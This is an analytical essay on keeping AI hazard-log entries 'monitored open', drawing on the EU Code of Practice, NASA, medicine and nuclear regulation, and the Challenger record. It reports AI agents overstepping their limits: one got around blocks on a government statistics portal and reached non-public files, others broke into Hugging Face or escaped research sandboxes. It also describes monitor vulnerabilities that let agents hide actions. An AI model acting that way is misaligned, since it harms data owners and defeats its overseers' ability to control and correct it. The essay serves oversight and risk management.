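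But the cabinet's entry was narrow too. It covered only the sharp edge, and a broader entry such as *Technicians get hurt while servicing the radar* would never have closed. Closing the narrow entry was still legitimate, because the engineers had fitted the strip, checked it and saved the next team from repeating the work. Repairing a filter path or removing a tool is finished work in the same sense.

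A few dozen narrow entries might cover nearly all the ways that servicing the cabinet could injure someone, but nobody knows what share of a general-purpose model's risk the closed entries cover, because nobody can list the rest. A team should therefore lower its assessment of the broad entry only when a repair gives it evidence that intrusions have become less likely or less harmful, no matter how many narrow entries it has closed.

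## How an entry is kept open under monitoring

The entry *attackers get past version 5's safeguards and receive working help* has no closing date, but the provider keeps selling version 5. Somebody has therefore accepted the risk, either by signing for it or by doing nothing. Under the status "monitored open", a named person accepts the present level of risk, and the team chooses indicators to watch and writes down in advance the triggers that require a new decision. When the team detects a change that meets a trigger, it reassesses the risk, acts, and records the decision. The cycle then repeats.

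### Accepting a level of risk

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, start from a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. They prefer to express it as probability times severity over a given period. Where severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can instead be a maximum probability for a described scenario, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance, as in aviation, but want developers to set and publish their own until that happens.

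Suppose the provider in the running example tolerates one successful intrusion a year. It estimates that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, that its safeguards fail in 1 in 100 attempts, that the model then completes the intrusion 3 times in 10, and that outside defences let through 1 in 10 of those. The expected number of intrusions is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.3 a year.

The distance between 0.3 and 1 is the safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice, as drafted by Samwald and colleagues, requires the margin to allow for the possibility that the model gains abilities after the assessment, that the assessment missed some, or that people get around the safeguards. The code doesn't specify the margin's size. If the provider chooses a factor of two, it will act when its estimate reaches 0.5 intrusions a year, but the code requires it to act earlier if it can reasonably foresee that the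 risk will soon be unacceptable.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

Nobody can observe "intrusions per year" directly, so the team needs measurable proxies. Campos and colleagues use key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, to track the danger. They use key control indicators, such as the number of times per month that users get past the safeguards, to track how well the safeguards work.

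If a risk indicator reaches a certain level, its paired control indicator must reach a matching one. In an example that Campos and colleagues call fictional, a model that scores 60% on the Cybench security challenges needs a specified level of protection against theft, to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Once a developer has set the tolerance and the risk level, these determine the required control level. If the developer can't reach it, development has to stop until it can.

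For the intrusion entry, the number of intrusions stays at or below 0.5 a year only if the completion rate multiplied by the safeguard failure rate is at most 0.5%, assuming the number of attempts and the outside defences stay the same.

| Completion rate once safeguards fail | Highest acceptable safeguard failure rate | Test attacks needed, with no failures, to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7% | about 180 |
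| 60% | 0.83% | about 360 |
| 100% | 0.5% | about 600 |

The last column assumes independent attacks and 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, 600 attacks would produce no failures only about 5% of the time. This is less reassuring than it looks because attackers don't pick their methods at random from the testers' list, and one new method that works every time could invalidate the result.

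Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch indicators outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime or better scaffolds. They concede that it remains difficult to tie any such measurement to a quantity of harm, so a threshold is partly a judgement even when it is stated as a precise number.

Their proposed risk register, the equivalent of a hazard log, has six fields for each risk:

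- the risk owner
- the level of risk before and after mitigation, for the developer's riskiest model
- the key risk indicators
- the state of the mitigations, with the key control indicators
- the mapping between the two kinds of indicator, with the expected residual risk
- an action plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources

This is a good basis for a monitored-open entry, but it needs a few additions. The entry should name the exact model version, because recording only the riskiest model could hide a change in a cheaper one. It should also say who accepted the risk, when, and how quickly someone has to respond to a trigger.

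The provider can connect the same measurements to its safety case. A dynamic safety case, which Cârlan and colleagues proposed for frontier AI in 2024, links its claims to live measurements. For example, the claim "safeguards fail in at most 1.7% of attacks" could be linked to the latest test results. If the measured rate rises to 2%, the team can see that the claim no longer holds and which conclusions depend on it. The method wouldn't help with a hazard that nobody had made a claim about.

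### Triggers under the EU code

Triggers can be numbers, events or dates. A number works when the team has a good indicator, and an event, such as connecting a new tool, works when the team lacks one. A date is a backstop in case nobody notices that the number has been reached or the event has happened.

Under Measure 1.2 of the code, a provider runs light evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. It can define the trigger points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, computing used per task, or the tools the model can use. The provider then widens the assessment or starts a full one, depending on the results, monitoring after release and any serious incidents.

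The conditions that would undo the provider's case for accepting a risk go into its Model Report to the EU's AI Office, under Measure 7.2. Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that case. The code's examples are:

- one of the stated conditions has occurred
- the model's abilities, tendencies or available tools have changed materially
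- its use, or the systems it is built into, have changed materially
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- testing methods have materially improved, or the old tests have turned out to be a poor guide

The incident example reaches beyond the provider's own products, since a break-in that used a competitor's similar model would count.

Providers must also send an updated report at least every six months for the models that are among their most capable on the market. A provider can skip the update only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report, the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

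The exception for unchanged models is the weakest of these, because it doesn't account for changes in the model's surroundings. The provider should still catch such changes through the event triggers, but the schedule was meant as a backup in case someone misses one. The schedule also excludes all but the provider's most capable models, even though more attackers may be able to afford a weaker, cheaper one.

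A recent release shows why price belongs among the indicators. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Terra to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers, with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, Terra matches Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. That benchmark doesn't measure intrusion, but a provider that had accepted a risk partly because attempts were expensive would need to review the entry.

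### The intrusion entry in full

A monitored-open entry for version 5 might look like this, with invented numbers throughout:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Attackers get past version 5's safeguards and receive working help with a network intrusion |
| Configuration | The exact weights of version 5, on the provider's servers, with the listed tools and up to 50 million tokens per attempt |
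| Owner | The manager for cyber misuse, who can restrict the service without further approval |
| Risk | 30 intrusions a year without safeguards, 0.3 with them |
| Decision | A named executive accepted 0.3 on 1 December; tolerance 1, action level 0.5 |
| Risk indicators | Completion rate in tests (30%); detected attempts (80 a month); cost per attempt; abilities of the best open-weight models |
| Control indicators | Safeguard failure rate in tests (1%); share of planted test attacks that monitoring catches (90%); time from alert to action |
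| Numerical triggers | Completion rate above 50%; more than 130 detected attempts a month; failure rate above 1.5%; detection of planted attacks below 80%; overall estimate above 0.5 |
| Event triggers | A confirmed intrusion; new weights or tools; a published way around the safeguards; a comparable open-weight release |
| Time limits | Review an urgent alert within 30 minutes; start reassessing within two days; decide within 14 |
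| Prepared actions | Suspend accounts; remove network tools; limit access to vetted customers; withdraw version 5 |
| Review date | 1 March; if nobody renews the acceptance, the network tools go off |
| History | Every earlier decision, with its evidence and its author |

The overall estimate also has a trigger because several small changes can add up. If the completion rate rises to 45%, the safeguard failure rate to 1.4% and attempts to 120 a month, each number is still below its own trigger, but the estimate triples to about 0.9 intrusions a year, close to the tolerance.

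The rule for the review date also matters because a busy executive can easily let the date pass. Under the rule, missing the date reduces the risk instead of letting the provider go on accepting it without anyone deciding to.

### What monitoring can detect

Measure 3.5 of the code lists methods for monitoring a model after release, including user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, logs that protect privacy, and searches of public forums, software repositories and known malware. Their usefulness depends heavily on whether the provider hosts the model.

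| What the provider wants to know | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What people ask and what the model does | Logs, filters and records of tool use | Only what users report or publish |
| What the model reasons before it acts | Available, though it may be incomplete | Not available from private copies |
| How people have altered the model | Fine-tuning records on its own service | Modified versions that people publish |
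| How well outsiders can elicit its abilities | Tests by evaluators with access | Tests by anyone, including with safeguards removed |
| Whether it has caused harm | Logs matched with reports from victims | Victims, malware and media reports, often with no link to a particular copy |

An open-weight model has the advantage in outside testing, because the provider of a hosted model has to arrange it. The code normally requires providers to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

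When a hosted model acts as an agent, its provider can monitor more than prompts and answers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how OpenAI checks the model's written reasoning, its actions and their wider context for signs that it is going beyond the user's instructions, such as opening sensitive information without authorisation.

Such monitoring is difficult when the events it looks for are rare. In the example, a billion uses a year include 1,000 attempts at intrusion. A filter that caught 90% of the attempts and wrongly flagged one harmless use in 1,000 would produce 900 true alarms and about a million false ones, too many for any team to investigate by hand. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI addresses this problem in its internal work by monitoring in stages.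 Detectors that use little computing check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers.

The count of detected attempts can also mislead. If it falls from 80 a month to 40, attackers may have given up, or they may have learned to look like ordinary customers. GTG-1002, the group in Anthropic's espionage case, misrepresented the purpose of its work. To tell the difference, the provider can plant test attacks and measure how many it detects. If monitoring catches 90% of the planted attacks and detects 80 real ones, the true number of real attacks is probably nearer 89. That estimate holds only if real attacks are about as easy to detect as the planted ones, and those from the attackers who worry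 a provider most are probably harder to detect.

A monitoring system also can't detect anything outside its coverage. Before August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and on training runs for its most capable models, and did not cover every use of tools in training, testing and research.

### Eighty-four days

The harm that occurs before anyone reacts depends on the rate of harmful events and on how long it takes to act:

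events before action = rate × delay

According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI researchers were using an internal model to study public spending on medicine in Australia. On 18 June 2026, the agent got around repeated blocks on the government's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files. OpenAI discovered the breach during a review in August and emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The agency took another five days to tell the country's cyber security centre. At one event a week, a delay of 84 days allows 12 events.

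Most of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew of the breach. It found out in August, which runs from the 44th to the 74th day after the breach, so discovery took at least 44 days and the email followed at most 40 days later. Faster notification would have shortened the delay, but by less than half. The agency's public mailbox was a small further obstacle, because staff checked it once a day and it attracted hoaxes.

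The known harm was limited. The material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Investigators are still checking whether the agent also wrote files to an internal server. Because this was OpenAI's own evaluation, the case is no guide to how long the company takes to notice a customer's misuse. A hazard log that covered only customer use would have missed the event.

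The simple formula assumes a steady rate. If a way around the safeguards spreads, the rate rises during the delay. Starting at *r* events a day and doubling every *m* days, the number of events in *D* days is

r × (m / ln 2) × (2^(D/m) − 1)

If the rate of events starts at one a week and doubles every 14 days, a delay of 84 days results in about 182 events, compared with 12 at a constant rate. Halving the delay to 42 days would cut the total to about 20. Fast detection is therefore most useful for hazards that spread.

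Deadlines in company procedures and the EU code address only part of the delay:

| Deadline | Clock starts when | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal alert | Monitoring surfaces concerning activity | 30 minutes (a target) |
| OpenAI's decision on a highest-priority alert | Staff receive the alert | 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the activity |
| EU report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider learns of its model's involvement | 2 days |
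| EU report on a serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |
| EU report on a death | The same | 10 days |
| EU report on serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The same | 15 days |
| Update to the Model Report | The provider learns of the grounds for it | "A reasonable amount of time" |

None of these deadlines starts running when the harm begins. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited at least ten days after discovering the breach to report it, so it would have missed the EU's five-day deadline if the breach counted as serious. But that deadline covers reports to authorities, and a report to the AI Office would not necessarily have reached the Australian agency. The intrusion entry should therefore have separate targets for detecting a breach, stopping it and telling the victim.

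### Why old logs may not predict a changed agent

Once monitoring finds a problem, the provider has to decide what to change. Suppose it wants a stricter filter on version 5's tool use. It could try to estimate from its records of millions of past sessions how much harm the filter would have prevented.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, examine when such a calculation is valid. They study an agent whose actions pass through a monitor, a second model that gives each action a risk score. A gate then uses the score to allow the action, stop the session, or refuse the action and let the agent try something else. To assess a new gate, they replay each recorded session up to the first step where the new gate would have acted differently.

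If the new gate would never have acted differently, the record stays as it is. If it would have stopped the session, the operator has to state the downside of stopping, such as an unfinished task, and keep any harm that had already happened in the record. If it would have refused one action and let the agent continue, nobody knows what the agent would have done next, because the logs contain no refusal.

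One of the paper's made-up sessions has four steps with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate set at 0.94 would stop the session at the third step, which would prevent harm at the fourth step but not at the second. A log that records only that harm occurred doesn't show which of these happened, however many sessions it holds. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the timing of harm raised the highest level of harm consistent with the evidence by up to 2.5 times.

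Zhao and colleagues then tested two gates that let the agent retry. A log of 7,200 sessions was not enough to decide whether either gate was acceptable. The researchers restored saved copies of the environment and reran only the sessions that each gate would have blocked. This gave the same decisions as live tests with half as many calls to the agent. The result comes from a small, isolated computing environment, and the method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't anticipate the new gate. When the researchers told the agent about the gate, their predictions failed. Attackers who hear about a new filter could cause the same problem.

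A new model version is even harder to reassess. The old logs are informative only for sessions where the new model would act as the old one did, and the two may differ at the first step. A provider that wants to reassess quickly should therefore plan in advance to record the order of actions, when any harm occurred, and enough saved states to rerun parts of a session. Otherwise, the team may detect a change within minutes but need weeks to find out whether its repair works.

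### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI took several of the actions a monitored-open entry would call for. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and extended monitoring to every use of that model with tools.

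On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI later described the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop developing or deploying systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard. That commitment is broad and includes no measurement to show when safeguards are insufficient. The rule for highest-priority alerts is closer to a proper trigger, because staff know what has to happen if they can't clear an alert in 30 minutes.

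The next pause came a month later, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a route that takes more work.

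The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By the standard applied to the radar cabinet, an unverified repair is not enough to close an entry. The fault was also in the monitoring itself, so any risk that OpenAI had accepted because of that monitoring needed to be reassessed.

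OpenAI also held back a model, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Holding back a model before release is the most effective of these actions because no customer has used the model and no outsider has a copy.

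These episodes show that a developer can stop valuable work when it finds a problem, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence that monitoring works early enough, because the July break-in and the September escape had both happened before OpenAI paused. Its review of past activity has since led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, which means the people affected by many earlier events had not been told.

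### Recording the decision

In each cycle, the team should record what it detected, when the event began, when somebody noticed it, and what it decided and why. It should record a decision to do nothing in the same detail. If detected attempts rise to 140 a month and the owner concludes that a security class caused the increase, the next owner will want to know what evidence supported that conclusion.

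The code requires every updated Model Report to include a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. The AI Office normally gets access within five business days of the provider approving the update. Developers already do some of this in public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September and gained a dated change log six days later. One change adds a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. A hazard log would also list the entries that somebody had accepted based on the earlier wording.

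## Whether "monitored open" can last

The provider in the running example can renew its acceptance of the intrusion entry every three months for as long as it sells version 5. Someone reading the hazard log can't tell whether each renewal was a real decision or a way to avoid one. An executive who keeps accepting the risk for three months at a time never has to defend accepting it permanently.

One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have made the executive refuse. If renewal depends on a test that version 5 could fail, and somebody can act on a failure, the provider can keep renewing without letting the risk gradually increase. But if every likely result leads to another three months, the provider has in effect closed the entry, even though it remains open on paper. Spaceflight, medicine and nuclear power all have risks that stay open for years, and each has a different way of ensuring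 that renewal can still be refused.

### NASA's "watch"

Under NASA's *NPR 8000.4C*, the agency's risk management rules since April 2022, a manager gives each risk exactly one status: accept, mitigate, watch, research, close, or refer to a higher level. A watched risk needs triggering events, decision points, dates or similar goals, and someone to track them. For an accepted risk, the manager records the assumptions behind the decision and how often to review them.

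"Monitored open" combines watching a risk with accepting it, which NASA keeps separate. The two overlap, because managers must also keep checking the assumptions behind risks they have accepted. NASA's rule on unlabelled acceptance matters more for AI. A manager who goes ahead despite a known risk, or waives a safety requirement, has accepted the risk and must justify it as such, even if nobody called the decision acceptance. By that rule, a developer that sells a model while "watching" a hazard has accepted the hazard and must justify doing so.

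NASA also requires officials other than the manager, called technical authorities, to agree that the safety case is sound and the risk acceptable. If they disagree, the decision goes up a level. When a risk threatens astronauts, their official spokesperson and their supervisors must consent on their behalf, and NASA's Administrator consents for the general public. Nobody has a comparable role for the hospitals and banks whose networks an AI model might help someone attack.

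### Medicines and missing information

European drug regulators expect a medicine's list of open risks to get shorter as evidence accumulates. A company that applies to sell a medicine in the EU submits a risk management plan covering three kinds of safety concern: known harms, suspected harms, and missing information. The European Medicines Agency last overhauled its advice on these plans in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017).

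Missing information means a gap in knowledge about an expected use or group of patients. A gap counts only if the company has a scientific reason to think that the medicine's safety might differ there. EMA lets companies remove a known harm from the plan once they understand it fully and doctors manage it as part of normal care. They can remove a suspected harm if new evidence counts against it, and missing information once they have the data. They can also remove a suspected harm or missing information if no feasible study is likely to reveal more.

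Esslinger, Quinn and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Management Plans*, describe how their employer, the drug company Janssen, applied this advice to 22 products. The median number of safety concerns per product fell from 18.5 to 3.5 after regulators had assessed the changes. Some concerns were removed because the company had learned enough, for example about long-term use, and others because EMA had narrowed the definitions or the harm was too rare to study further. The remaining concerns were ones that somebody could act on, but the medicines had not become correspondingly safer.

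AI developers could borrow the idea of missing information from medicine regulation. A log entry such as *nobody has tested version 5 with the new network tool, and similar tools improved version 4* would give the team a specific test to run. But developers should not copy the rule that removes an item when further studies are unlikely to reveal more, because it would remove the hazards they understand least. Missing information about a medicine also has to concern its approved use, whereas the worst uses of an AI model are mostly ones its developer forbids.

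Medicines also have the advantage that their active substance stays the same, so ten years of reports from doctors and patients are about one product. Those reports continue even after a company removes a concern from its plan. EMA advises companies to reconsider the whole list of concerns when they renew the licence after five years, and again at about eight or nine years, but few AI models will stay in service that long.

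### Ten-year reviews of nuclear plants

The risk of core damage at a nuclear plant is the closest match to a permanently open entry, because nobody expects to close it while the reactor runs. Many countries require a periodic safety review of each plant, usually every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) divides the review into 14 subjects, including ageing, hazard analysis and lessons from other plants. The operator compares the plant with current standards as well as those it was built to, looks for reasonable improvements, and has to justify running the plant until the next review. The United States relies on continuous oversight and licence renewal instead.

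Reviewing a reactor every ten years works because it ages slowly and inspectors watch it between reviews. AI changes much faster. By AISI's February 2026 estimate, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 56% between reviews three months apart. Version 5 may not improve that fast, but the other models that attackers can combine with it might.

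| | What stays the same between reviews | Who can refuse to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Most of the design, under configuration control | Higher management, if a technical authority objects |
| Medicine | The active substance | EU and national regulators |
| Nuclear plant | The site, the main structures and the operator | The national regulator |
| Hosted AI model | The weights of one version, but not its users or their tools | Usually the developer itself |
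| Open-weight AI model | The original file, but not altered copies | Nobody, once the weights are out |

### The Challenger record

NASA also tracked open problems in the 1980s, and the method failed. The space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in sections, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986, gas escaped through a joint in the right booster, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, published the records of how NASA and the boosters' maker, Morton Thiokol, had tracked the problem with the joints.

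The shuttle's engineers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one by 0.053 inches. By 1984, flight reviewers were accepting such damage because analysis put the maximum erosion at 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in a test, which left a margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, the main O-ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring held, but gas eroded it too.

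#### Six waivers

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint in July 1985. Under Marshall's guidance, a constraint stayed in force until the team had resolved the problem or could show that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for all six flights between then and Challenger's last.

Mulloy testified that a constraint meant the reviewers had to "address" the problem, and Rogers asked whether he meant "think about it". Mulloy said he meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. This was a real check, but weaker than the guidance required, because the reviewers were asking whether the damage was worse than before instead of whether it would happen again.

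Mulloy had reasons for the waivers. Technicians now tested the nozzle joint for leaks at a higher pressure, which he believed would reveal a main ring that could not seal. A revised analysis predicted that the backup ring would lose at most 0.075 inches, and a ring had survived a loss of 0.125 inches in tests. But the April flight had just shown that the earlier analysis left out an important way for the joint to fail.

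Also, the constraint was on the nozzle joint, whereas the joint that destroyed Challenger was a field joint, one of those between the booster's main sections. Marshall's record for field joints listed no constraint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the analysis was wrong for one kind of joint, it should have been suspect for the other. NASA's senior managers apparently didn't know about the constraint, although the agency's rules required Marshall to report it to them.

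#### A problem closed on paper

In December 1985, according to Thiokol's Brian Russell, Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems closed, especially those open for six months or more. On 6 December, Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, including planned tests and the work of a task force that was still looking for a solution. Four days later, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problems, included its plan for improving the seals, and acknowledged that a full solution would take some time.

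On 23 January 1986, an entry in Marshall's tracking system stated that the "problem is considered closed". Challenger flew five days later. When the commission asked Russell why he had proposed closing a problem he was still trying to fix, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." He also used the example of a loose bolt to explain how closure normally worked. The engineers had changed their procedures, verified the change and only then closed the problem, much as the team did with the radar cabinet.

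Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor project, testified that the closure was a mistake. They had rejected Thiokol's request, but the staff who ran the tracking system had recorded it as accepted. The review for Challenger's last flight therefore received no warning of an open constraint, and there is no record of a waiver for it. Nobody had corrected the entry by May, more than three months after the accident.

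The mistaken closure probably did not cause the launch. Mulloy testified that he would have acted the same way if the constraint had still been listed, which is believable because it had already been waived six times. Listing the problem as open had stopped protecting the crew well before anyone marked it closed.

An AI developer can make both mistakes. It can renew an entry for the same reason so many times that nobody considers refusing to renew it, or close an entry because of a safeguard that nobody has yet built and tested. To prevent the first mistake, it could send an entry to a more senior person after two renewals on unchanged reasoning.

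A team can also misread good data. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold. The managers compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. When those are included, O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. A developer that keeps records only of misuse could miss a pattern in the same way.

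### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called what had happened "normalization of deviance". A group finds a reason to accept something that violates its own standards, then uses that decision as the standard for the next case. Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the boosters were safe. If she is right, honest people who keep a good log can still drift into accepting a dangerous risk.

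The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, had compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to worry less about the next flight. An AI developer could reason the same way about a quarter with no known intrusions. At the 0.3 intrusions a year it expects, the chance of a quarter without one is about 93%. If the true rate is 1.2 a year, which is above the developer's tolerance, the chance is still about 74%. One quarter without a known intrusion is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

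Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had substituted culture for power as the explanation. In his view, managers had used their authority to override engineers who knew better. The record partly supports him. A Marshall memo had called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" in 1979, and in July 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in writing that people could die. These engineers had not come to see the damage as normal, but the official reviews kept describing it as acceptable as it grew worse.

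The idea also relies on hindsight. Organisations accept many departures from their standards, and researchers mostly study the few that end in disaster, so a developer can't use the term to identify which renewal is dangerous. The developer can still guard against the causes given in both explanations by comparing each renewal with the original standard, to limit drift, and by giving someone outside the project the power to refuse it.

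### Whether the team can keep up

Even a team with good judgement needs enough time to reassess its entries. Anthropic made five releases between 9 June and 28 September 2026, an average of one every 28 days, or about 20 working days. If each release reopened 30 entries and each entry took four staff-days to reassess, the team would have 120 staff-days of work every 20 working days and would need six full-time assessors to keep pace. The 30 entries and four staff-days are assumptions, since no developer has published figures for this work.

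With *A* reassessments arriving per release and *C* finished in the same period, the backlog after *n* releases is

n × (A − C)

as long as *A* is larger than *C*. Five assessors finish 25 entries per release and fall five behind each time. After 13 releases, about a year at this rate, 65 entries are waiting, and the number continues to grow without limit.

Six assessors are enough only if nothing goes wrong. In the simplest model of a queue, with jobs arriving at random and a single team that handles them one at a time, the average number of unfinished jobs is

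ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. As ρ approaches 1, the average grows without limit.

| Assessors | Share of capacity in use | Average unfinished entries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 3 |
| 7 | 86% | 6 |
| 6 | 100% | No limit |

The real queue would be longer, because a release reopens many entries at once and releases are unevenly spaced. Anthropic's last two came six days apart, with four working days between them. In that time, six assessors would finish six of the first 30 entries. The other 24 would remain when the next 30 arrived, and the combined 54 would take the team more than seven weeks. If new scaffolds and rival models also reopened another six entries between releases, the team would need 7.2 assessors.

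A developer can reduce the work by automating tests and reusing evidence that doesn't depend on the model version. If that halves the time per entry, three assessors can keep pace with the releases. But the developer can be certain of keeping up only if each release waits until the team has finished the reassessments it requires, which limits the pace of releases to the pace of assessment.

Two space shuttle launches were about as close together. Flight 61-A launched on 30 October 1985 and flight 61-B on 26 November, 27 days later. The O-rings had been damaged on 61-A, but nobody mentioned this at the top-level review for 61-B. The record doesn't show that a lack of time was the reason.

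### Objections

#### Acceptance by default

A critic could say that "monitored open" is a respectable name for doing nothing. Mulloy's waivers show that the usual safeguard, requiring someone to sign each renewal, is not enough. Switching off the network tools when nobody renews, as in the intrusion entry, guards against forgetting to sign but not against signing carelessly. Each renewal should therefore also require new evidence.

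#### Too many open entries

A long list of open entries can make the important ones harder to notice. Suppose a log has 200 monitored-open entries with four indicators each, and each indicator gives one false alarm a year. The team gets 800 false alarms a year, more than three every working day, and may begin to dismiss them without looking. Regulators asked Janssen to combine concerns in its plans when they shared a cause and could be handled in the same way. An AI developer could similarly combine scenarios that share indicators to shorten its list. It can also close narrow entries once it has finished the work on them. It shouldn't close entries just because they are old, as Marshall apparently wanted to.

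#### No power over released weights

A developer can't withdraw downloaded copies, so monitoring gives it no way to enforce the limit it accepted. The developer's warnings may still help others defend themselves.

#### Commercial pressure

A developer may also be able to act but choose not to. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would do little good if others carried on, and could let the least careful developers set the pace.

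That argument is reasonable as a claim about the total risk from AI, but it is a problem for a hazard log because the trigger no longer depends only on the hazard. "Stop if the estimate exceeds one intrusion a year" becomes "stop if it exceeds one a year and we are well ahead", and a developer is least likely to be well ahead when competition is strongest. An executive who signs an entry expecting the company to stop can't rely on that condition.

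Developers can reduce the problem by preparing actions that cost much less than pausing development, such as switching off a model's network tools. A company is more likely to go through with these. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also show that a developer may stop expensive work without a precise rule that requires it. But the people exposed to the risk have no assurance that it will do so again, which is why the older industries let someone outside the project refuse permission.

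### Conditions for a status that lasts

These cases suggest six conditions that a monitored-open entry has to meet. A hosted model can meet all of them in principle, but an open-weight model can't.

| Condition | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The present risk is within a fixed tolerance, set before the first acceptance | Possible | Possible, but the estimate must cover altered copies and future tools |
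| Each renewal needs new evidence, and the risk falls if nobody renews | Possible: tools or access switch off | Impossible: the copies keep working |
| Somebody outside the project can refuse | Possible, but uncommon | Only before release |
| The team finishes its reassessments before the next release | Possible, if releases wait | Possible for new models, but outsiders can alter old ones at any time |
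| An action remains that lowers the risk faster than harm builds up | Possible, if the provider detects misuse soon enough | Not for the developer; defenders may have one |
| Only verified work can close an entry | Possible | Possible for narrow entries |

For a hosted model, the third condition is probably the furthest from being met. The EU's AI Office sees providers' reports on their most capable models, but renewals can take effect without its approval. A provider could give its own safety staff a veto, as NASA does in part with its technical authorities, but they would still work for the company that wants to sell the model. An outside body with the power to refuse renewal would be better. Until one exists, a provider can truthfully describe an entry as monitored open, but it is asking the public to trust its judgement about when to stop.

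If a hosted model fails one of the other conditions, the provider usually knows what to do. It can delay a release if it has too few assessors, or restrict the model if it has no evidence for a renewal. If it will do neither, it should record that it has accepted the risk without a working limit.

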